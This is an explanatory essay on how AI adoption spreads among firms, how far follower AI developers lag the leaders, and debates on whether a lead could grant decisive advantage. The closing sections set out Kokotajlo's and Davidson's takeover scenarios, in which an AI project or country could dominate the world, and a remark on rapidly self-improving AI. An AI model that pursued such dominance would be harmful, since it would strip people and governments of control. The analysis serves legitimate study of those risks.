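AI is a clearer case of fast change, and any firm with an internet connection can buy access to most of the leading models. Like earlier technologies in poor countries, AI has reached firms quickly, but they have often made only limited use of it.

Larger American firms are ahead in using AI. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December and May, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but not significantly among smaller ones. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used the same survey and found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or finance. Among very large firms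 in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60% used AI.

Colajanni (2026) finds in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* that small and medium-sized firms also lag behind large ones in every European country examined. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* that large firms across the OECD are more than twice as likely as the average firm to use AI.

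Large firms are not necessarily more productive. In the OECD's data for the 2000s, frontier firms in services employed no more people than other firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI use was higher at productive firms, but also at young ones. Overall, 69% of the surveyed firms used AI, compared with about 20% in the Census Bureau's data. The gap is probably due in part to the many tiny businesses that the Bureau includes.

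Firms that had already invested in their own organisation were also more likely to adopt AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared American listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with those that did not. The median buyer had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-buyer had $210 million and 424. Buyers had higher revenue per employee than similar companies, and had spent more in earlier years on research, software, and sales and administration. One would expect this if AI needs complementary inputs. But some non-buyers certainly used other companies' AI, and the study does not cover small private firms.

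Management also seems to matter. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) compared Europe and the United States and found that AI adoption was closely linked to how firms manage their employees and whether they encourage employees to use AI.

### Is AI widening the gap?

The gap in how much firms use AI has grown quickly on one measure. *Enterprise signals*, a report by OpenAI, ranks the company's business customers each month by how much text its models generate per active user. The top 10% of customers generated 2.6 times as much as those in the middle in January 2026, and the top 10% in June generated 8.3 times as much.

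This is weaker evidence of a growing lead than it seems. OpenAI picks the top 10% afresh each month, so the group may contain different firms each time, as with the OECD's frontier, and OpenAI does not average over several months. Much of the rise also reflects the spread of agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and generate far more text than a chatbot does. By June, OpenAI's coding agent accounted for 64% of the text. A firm can triple its use of AI through agents without producing useful software.

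There is also little sign yet that heavier users earn more. Among ChatGPT Enterprise customers, Chatterji and colleagues found no meaningful link between revenue per employee and the amount of text generated per employee, after adjusting for other differences. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, criticises them for using revenue from before the firms adopted the product, which cannot show whether adoption raised revenue. Forlini also notes that OpenAI employed or paid all five of the study's authors. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also found that deeper adopters did not consistently have higher revenue per employee up to 2025.

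Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. For comparison, the productivity ratio between frontier and other firms in the OECD's data rose by 2 to 3% every year. But the executives answered before AI agents spread widely, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

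Some studies do find productivity gains from AI. One, listed in a review of research on firms, *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), used the European Investment Bank's survey of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024. It found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms. If that continues, AI will widen the gap because large firms both adopt it more often and gain more when they do.

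Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, expects the slower firms to catch up. Interviewed for *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026), he compared AI to the internet, where early adopters surged ahead and the others followed once the benefits were clear. The OECD's figures give little support to this comparison. Other firms did get the internet, but their productivity hardly grew as it spread, and they were further behind the leaders in 2013 than in 2001.

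### Why AI helps weaker workers more than weaker firms

By contrast, studies of individual workers have found that AI tools narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The number of problems they solved per hour rose by about 15% on average and by about 30% among the less skilled, while the best workers gained little. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that the gap also narrowed when they gave professionals ChatGPT for short writing tasks.

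These results are consistent with the figures on adoption, because in both studies the researchers or the employer supplied the tool and chose a task that suited it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap between AI power users* similarly suggests that AI may reduce differences only among people who use it regularly. Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% in weaker firms that use it and by 15% in stronger ones, but only 20% of weaker firms use it, compared with 40% of stronger ones. Each group then gains 6% on average, and the productivity ratio between them does not change. The Census Bureau's adoption rates for small and large firms also differ by about a factor of two.

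Weaker firms may also lack the judgement to use AI well. When Nicholas Otis and his co-authors gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the stronger businesses' results improved by 15% or more, while the weaker ones' fell by nearly 10%. Unlike a support agent, who has a supervisor and a narrow task, a business owner must decide which advice to follow.

Small firms can gain a great deal from a new technology when another company develops it for them. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese online marketplace that built generative AI into the software its sellers already used. The platform developed the models, supplied the data and turned them into ready-made tools, so sellers did not need their own engineers or years of spending on software, the inputs that Bessen and De Ridder think protect leading firms. Among sellers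 with yearly sales below 5 million yuan, adopting the tools raised monthly sales by 51.6%, with the largest proportional gains for the smallest sellers. But the study measures sales, not productivity, and leaves out the larger sellers, so it cannot show whether small firms gained on the marketplace's leaders.

Young firms may gain more from AI than old ones. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 American small businesses. Regular users of AI made about $47,000 more in the first year, but firms at least eight years old gained nothing. This resembles the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, in which experience with an old technique makes a new one less attractive. The result may also just reflect that young businesses already growing fast are more willing to pay for AI.

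## AI models since 2022: how far behind the followers are

AI developers lead one another by months, not years. OpenAI had the clearest early lead. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other developer matched GPT-4 for almost a year. By late 2026, the leading American developers were nearly level. Chinese developers have usually been six to nine months behind since 2024, but the best models now improve faster, so the same delay means a larger gap in capability.

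### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

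METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Those two horizons alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

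The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not affect the ratio between a leader and a follower.

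Horizons on test tasks are also a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models do worse on the newer METR tests that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

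The research group Epoch AI measures progress more broadly by combining many benchmarks into one index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI cautions that the measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models.

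The index has no natural zero, so ratios between models' scores are meaningless, but the gap in points and the lag in months are still useful.

### How long followers take to match the leader

The next table uses the index scores that Epoch AI had compiled by September 2026. It shows how many months passed after the release of a record-setting model before another developer released one that scored at least as high, and how many passed before a Chinese developer did.

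| Leading model | Released | Months until another developer matched it | Months until a Chinese developer matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 11.6 (Anthropic) | 18.2 (Alibaba) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 2.8 (OpenAI) | 6.2 (DeepSeek) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 4.3 (DeepSeek) | 4.3 (DeepSeek) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 3.4 (Google) | 7.2 (Alibaba) |
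| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 7.1 (Google) | 9.4 (Moonshot) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.4 (Google) | 8.0 (Zhipu) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 4.1 (Anthropic) | 7.1 (Moonshot) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 1.5 (Anthropic) | not by mid-August 2026 |

OpenAI's rivals caught up much faster after GPT-4, and in November 2026 the gap almost disappeared. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 in its 11 November newsletter, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

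Five points equaled about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, but would have equaled ten months at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. The score of 174 was also near the top of the range given by Epoch AI's trend for that week, 164 to 174.

Training a new model takes months, so OpenAI cannot have caught up in eight days by copying Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies must have been developing their models at the same time. Very short lags between the top developers are therefore evidence that they are working in parallel with similar resources, but little evidence of how fast any of them could copy an advance it did not expect.

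China's lag was shortest just after reasoning models introduced a new technique. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's first reasoning models before Google or Anthropic did. DeepSeek had the second-highest score of any developer for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But OpenAI had already released a stronger model, o1, which Chinese developers took seven months to match. New generations of memory chips similarly gave followers a chance to catch up.

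An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag in the table is 18 months because Epoch AI has since revised its scores. Under the revised scores, an Alibaba model from June 2024 fell less than one point short of GPT-4, and the next attempt came three months later.

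### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. By contrast, according to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

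Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months looks too short, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models and the table puts Chinese developers about seven months behind. The estimate is short mainly because Epoch AI used a lenient test. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date at which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which takes about seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

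### What biases the measurements

Small differences in score can change a lag by months. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3, far less than the margin of error. If it had scored slightly higher, o3's lag in the table would be 2.8 months instead of 7.1. Because of this, no single row is reliable, and the fall from almost a year to a few months is more convincing than any change since 2024.

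Some developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Its *Open-weight models* reports that they lagged by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. These lags are longer than the four-month average, as one would expect if tuning makes the followers look closer to the leaders than they are, but each was measured on only a narrow skill.

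Release dates are a poor guide to when a company first had a capability. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, according to Epoch AI's data, almost four months before releasing it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored three points below o1, the best model then on sale, but seven points below the version of o3 that OpenAI released that April. Companies may hold models back for safety, for commercial reasons or to keep them from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not test it. Its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, passed some requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one index.

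Unreleased models probably make China's lag look shorter than it is, since American developers have more computing power and stronger reasons for secrecy. Between two American companies, unreleased models could make the gap look either shorter or longer than it is, because the company that seems to be behind may just be slower to release.

### Converting months into task length

If a follower repeats the leader's path, the ratio between their time horizons is:

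ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

This is the basic relation, exp(gL), with growth expressed as a doubling time.

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

A follower six months behind could once complete tasks a little more than half as long as the leader's. At the current pace of progress, it can complete tasks less than a third as long. To keep the earlier ratio of 1.8 between the leader's task length and its own, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three months.

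The leading American developers have cut their lags by more than that. Being 11.6 months behind GPT-4 meant a ratio of about 3.1 at the old pace, while being 1.5 months behind GPT-5.5 Pro means a ratio of 1.3 at the new one. Chinese developers have not, so the ratio for a typical lag of seven months has risen from 2.0 to 3.8. The absolute gap has grown far more. In March 2025, with a frontier horizon of one hour, a Chinese model seven months behind would have had a horizon of about 30 minutes. In November 2026, with a frontier horizon of 27 hours, it would have a horizon of about seven hours, a gap of 20 hours.

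These ratios are calculated by applying lags from a broad index to a set of software tasks, not measured directly. METR had tested only a few Chinese models by the middle of 2026. The lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity suggests that the index is not badly misleading about software. But a follower that has tuned its models to short, familiar problems would do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts.

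### What helps followers keep up

Copying is easier in AI than in chipmaking because much of the knowledge is published or can be worked out from a finished product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Knowing that a method works also encourages rivals to invest in it, much as knowing that an atomic bomb was possible helped Soviet physicists.

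A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. American companies can also copy the methods that Chinese companies publish.

Followers can also send a rival's model many questions and train their own models to give similar answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation from DeepSeek's own R1 model worked well for a larger model but poorly for a small one. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%.

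Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. It does not replace the costly stage in which a reasoning model learns from its own trial and error. It also requires access to the rival's best model, so it works only once that model is on sale.

Researchers who change employers take methods with them, as engineers who moved between chipmakers did. But the richest companies can usually outbid the rest. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. So staff moves probably do more to keep the leading American companies level with each other than to help followers elsewhere.

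The cost of reaching a given level of capability also keeps falling. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Falling costs help a follower reach the leader's present level, but they do less to help the follower catch up, since the leader can use the same savings to build something better.

### What keeps followers behind

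Lack of computing power is the main obstacle for most followers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers need it for experiments as well as for training and running models, so a follower with less also finds fewer improvements of its own. American export controls limit how much Chinese companies can buy, though some rent it abroad or obtain smuggled chips. Epoch AI concludes that better methods and distillation probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

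That conclusion is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The computing power used to train the largest American and Chinese models has diverged somewhat, but the lag in capability has not clearly grown. Epoch AI attributes this to a roughly stable difference in total computing power, though it lacks good data on developers' total budgets. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

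As companies have gained more to hide, secrecy has become more important. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research, but then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records the company's explanation that such information "could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that Anthropic thinks its methods are worth copying, but it doesn't show how many months secrecy adds to the company's lead.

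METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the speed-up is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it for research, while rivals cannot use it in their own research or train on its answers.

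How faster progress affects the lag depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and both sides advance at the same pace. If only the leader doubles its pace for a year, the follower will need 19 months at its own pace to reach the leader's year-end level. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, and the follower can cover it in three and a half months at the new pace.

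So far, using AI in research has not given Anthropic a measurable lasting lead over OpenAI, which also uses its own models for research. Developers with a tenth of the computing power have weaker models and can run far fewer copies of them, so they may gain less. This is still a prediction. Nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese developer, and scores up to August 2026 do not show an increase in the number of months by which Chinese models trail.

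## What writers on AI have inferred from these episodes

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Robin Hanson, an economist, concluded in 2008 that first movers gain less with each great acceleration of growth. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that an acceleration shortens the lead an actor needs to dominate everyone else. Much of the disagreement comes from how each writer measures a lead and whom he counts as the follower.

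### Have first movers gained less each time?

Hanson divides the past into long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimated how far the first group to make each change displaced everyone else. A few thousand early humans were the ancestors of nearly everyone alive now. Farmers who moved into new regions contributed only 20 to 50% of the later population there, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. For industry, he considered Western Europe, which had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. He doubted that more than half of today's population descends from them, and put their relative gain at less than 2.5 times. His own figures allow up to 2.8, but they still show less displacement than in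 the earlier transitions.

The next day, in Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three reasons for the pattern:

- A first mover's head start may last for a fixed fraction of the time growth takes to double. Shorter doubling times then leave fewer generations in which one lineage can displace others.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new method can spread without its inventors replacing everyone else.
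- Groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.

He expected only moderate inequality from the next jump, and no takeover by a lone AI in somebody's basement.

Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* allows a check on the British example.

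| Share of world output | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Rest of Western Europe | 16.8% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| United States | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Asia without Japan | 62.2% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 36.0% | 21.9% |

Hanson understates Britain's gain on its neighbours. British output rose from 15% of the rest of Western Europe's in 1700 to 37% in 1870, though much of that rise came from population growth. But he is right that outsiders lost far more. Asia's share of world output fell by more than half between 1820 and 1913, and by then European governments ruled much of Asia and Africa. One of his readers objected that inequality in power matters, not inequality in numbers of descendants, and Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in output. "Moderate inequality" therefore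 describes the gap between Britain and France much better than the gap between Britain and India.

His first reason also assumes that the lag shrinks in proportion to the increase in growth, which would keep the ratio between leader and follower the same. Comin and Mestieri's figures on when new technology arrived in poor countries fit that assumption, but the gap in how intensively countries used it widened.

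Another reader pointed out that a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, whereas anyone could inspect a farm or take apart a machine. This difference matters less than it seemed to in 2008, because rivals reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning models within months without seeing the code.

### How long a lead would have been enough?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could dominate even if the future is, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had taken Christiano's slogan to mean that no project could dominate, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A lead of three years should then be enough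 if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

The conversion is sound as arithmetic, since exp(gL) stays the same when the growth rate g rises tenfold and the lag L falls to a tenth. The historical claim is harder to test because no great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others. As evidence, Kokotajlo cites how quickly warships and aircraft became obsolete and how easily small advanced countries conquered large empires. He was wrong to suppose that one new battleship could beat a whole fleet of the previous type, but the claim is plausible for navies because 30 years covered several generations of ships.

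It is much less plausible that a 30-year lead would be overwhelming for economies. Britain had reached France's 1850 income per head about 55 years earlier, but British incomes had since grown by only about 0.7% a year, so Britain was just 1.5 times as rich. A 30-year lead is overwhelming only in technologies that improve quickly, and with ironclads, dreadnoughts and the atomic bomb, the leader was never much more than four years ahead.

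Kokotajlo also overstated one of his examples. He imagined the leader's advantage narrowing to six months during the takeoff and equated this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to match a 30-year lead.

### Hoarded ideas and two cars

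Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project can pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, which sceptics had told him was necessary. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard is ahead, even if the others together discover far more. If it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than anyone else, its lead in ideas keeps growing.

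A few months later Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance still grows slightly but the time between them shrinks sharply.

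Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If public research speeds up so that the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it needs less than four months to gain those 30. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to keep 300 ideas to itself.

By Kokotajlo's conversion, a four-month lead after the acceleration is worth about as much as a three-year lead was at the old speed, so the leader is no better off than before. His original argument worked only if the lead stayed at three years as technology sped up, which would have made it worth 30 years or more at the old speed. He concluded that the argument was wrong.

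He still thought that the lead required for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of a few months to three years are common in technology. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. Christiano agreed with him that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could.

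Whether faster progress widens a lead depends partly on how much of that progress is public. In chipmaking, ASML's machines have helped all of its customers, including the ones that trailed Intel. In AI, published methods have helped followers in the same way. But METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of its own models, some of which nobody outside can use. If leading companies come to keep most of what their models discover private, a lead of a given number of months will be worth more as progress accelerates.

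Kokotajlo also continued to think that leaks and spying might speed up less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He had pointed out that the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb despite having spies in the American project. This is weak evidence, since most of the delay came from starting in earnest later. He thought Britain failed to keep its textile machines secret because it had to guard a whole economy, which leaks more than one company does. That is reasonable, although a company can also lose its secrets when a few senior engineers leave, as TSMC found with Liang Mong-song.

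### Britain as a precedent for the leading AI country

Tom Davidson, in a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, used a different precedent from the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70% after it develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, to eight-thirds, the United States would produce 73% of world output.

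Maddison's figures show Britain's share rising eightfold only when measured from 1500, long before the Industrial Revolution, and it had already grown 2.5-fold by 1700. Davidson's note gives the period as 1500 to 1900.

| Period | Rise in Britain's share of world output | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 8.0 times | 73% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.2 times | 51% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.7 times | 37% |

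The dates matter because Davidson's argument requires the leader to have more than half of world output. He expects growth to accelerate after AGI, because a country can spend its output on more AI workers, who then produce more output. The largest economy would grow fastest. But countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so if the leader had less than half, the rest of the world could trade together and outgrow it.

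Britain never had more than about a tenth of world output, and no country in Maddison's table has more than a third. Part of Britain's rise also came from population growth, although a country that could manufacture AI workers would have a similar source of growth. Davidson's case is stronger for an alliance than for a single country, since the United States and its main allies already produce about half of world output.

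Davidson illustrates the effect of acceleration with two countries, one 50% richer than the other. At 3% growth, the richer country is 14 years ahead. If output began doubling every two years and the lag stayed at 14 years, the richer country would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as rich. The objection he finds most convincing is that the poorer country could avoid this by copying faster and so shortening its lag.

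### Would followers copy at human speed?

Davidson gives several reasons to expect copying. Followers can learn from a public demonstration of an AI model, or buy a new robot and take it apart. American companies would also earn the most from their AI by combining it with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. They would therefore help build the new machines in countries such as Germany, and the US government would have to forbid profitable sales to stop the technology from spreading. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls.

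Kokotajlo replied that if AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. He also expected spying to become much harder once AI systems, not people, did the secret work.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed for followers with equally good AI, but thought that during a very fast takeoff, AI six months behind the leader's would be too weak to help in time. Davidson found that plausible, but said followers could still recover if progress in AI software slowed before the leader had rebuilt its industry. The leader would also need suppliers such as ASML, which could wait a few months and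 deal with a rival instead.

The atomic bomb is a useful test of Kokotajlo's view because the United States and the Soviet Union both had to build an industry to make it. Building reactors slowed the Soviet Union about as much as it had slowed the United States. For Kokotajlo to be right, AI would have to speed up the leader's construction while followers kept building at the old pace. This could happen if the leader kept its best AI and robots to itself. SMIC's growing lag shows how far a follower can fall behind when it cannot buy the leader's tools.

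In Sytsma's simulations, followers gained much more by acting while the economic gap was still small than by trying to stop the leader later. Followers would therefore have good reason to act before knowing which of the two writers was right.

### A second Great Divergence?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI might widen the gap between countries as industrialization did. The council ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies. But the council also cites a Microsoft report that found the best Israeli model was only 11 months behind the best American one. Israel ranked last among the seven countries with a model in the top 200.

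The council leaves AGI out of its analysis and does not fully answer its own question. It ends with the administration's plans for American dominance, but the nineteenth-century precedent gives limited support to that goal. Industrialization opened a wide gap between countries that industrialized and those that did not, but it did not keep Britain ahead of the United States.

The council's figures on use are more relevant to a second divergence than its figures on investment. In 2024, middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use and low-income countries for less than 1%. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) similarly argue that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends more on capacity than on access.

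*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay by Rafael Latham-Proença for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives a more detailed forecast. It begins with the widening income gap between Britain and Mali, and compares rich and poor countries to cyclists who stay 30 seconds apart, but whose distance from each other grows when the leader starts downhill.

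In the model, machines do a growing share of tasks in rich countries over 15 years, until growth reaches 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the essay's technical note, derives this fixed delay from the falling cost of automation. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country automates about ten years later. For example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Malawi. The reasoning resembles Allen's account of the spinning jenny.

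In Latham-Proença's scenario, average income in developing countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. That result follows almost entirely from assuming a ten-year delay and 18% annual growth, since ten years of growth at that rate multiplies income about fivefold. The essay says that poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones about six to eight years after rich ones, but Latham-Proença chose ten years because poor countries have used new technologies much less intensively even after getting them. A delay of seven years would make the factor about 3.2, and the extra wait of about three years on Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend would make it about 1.6.

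Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many followers never completed the path, even late, and that electricity still does not reach everyone generations after its invention. The few that did catch up used low wages to enter export industries, and AI might close that route by automating the same jobs. Latham-Proença accepted that assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic and replied that a lower endpoint for poor countries would make faster catch-up matter even more.

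Andersen's objection fits the history better than the model does. It also applies to the essay's more hopeful scenario, in which AI speeds up growth only temporarily and poor countries catch up by going through the same boom later, because a country that never automates would miss the boom.

### Which technologies are races?

Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that winning a technology race matters much less than people suppose. He was answering those who opposed slowing AI development because China might win. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but electricity, cars and computers did not let any country rule the others, and every developed country now has all three.

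Alexander considered nuclear weapons an exception because a country either has them or does not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals still had planes that were only somewhat worse, but countries without an atomic bomb had no close substitute. He expected AI to resemble the stealth bomber unless it began to improve itself so fast that a small lead became enormous overnight. In that case, he thought controlling the AI would matter far more than which country built it.

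Edison and the dye industry are good examples of how little an inventor's nationality can matter. But Alexander's test leaves out the countries that never developed, where the income gap widened even though these technologies arrived. The United States also gained on Britain partly by using machinery more widely, so a technology without a single winner can still shift the balance of power.

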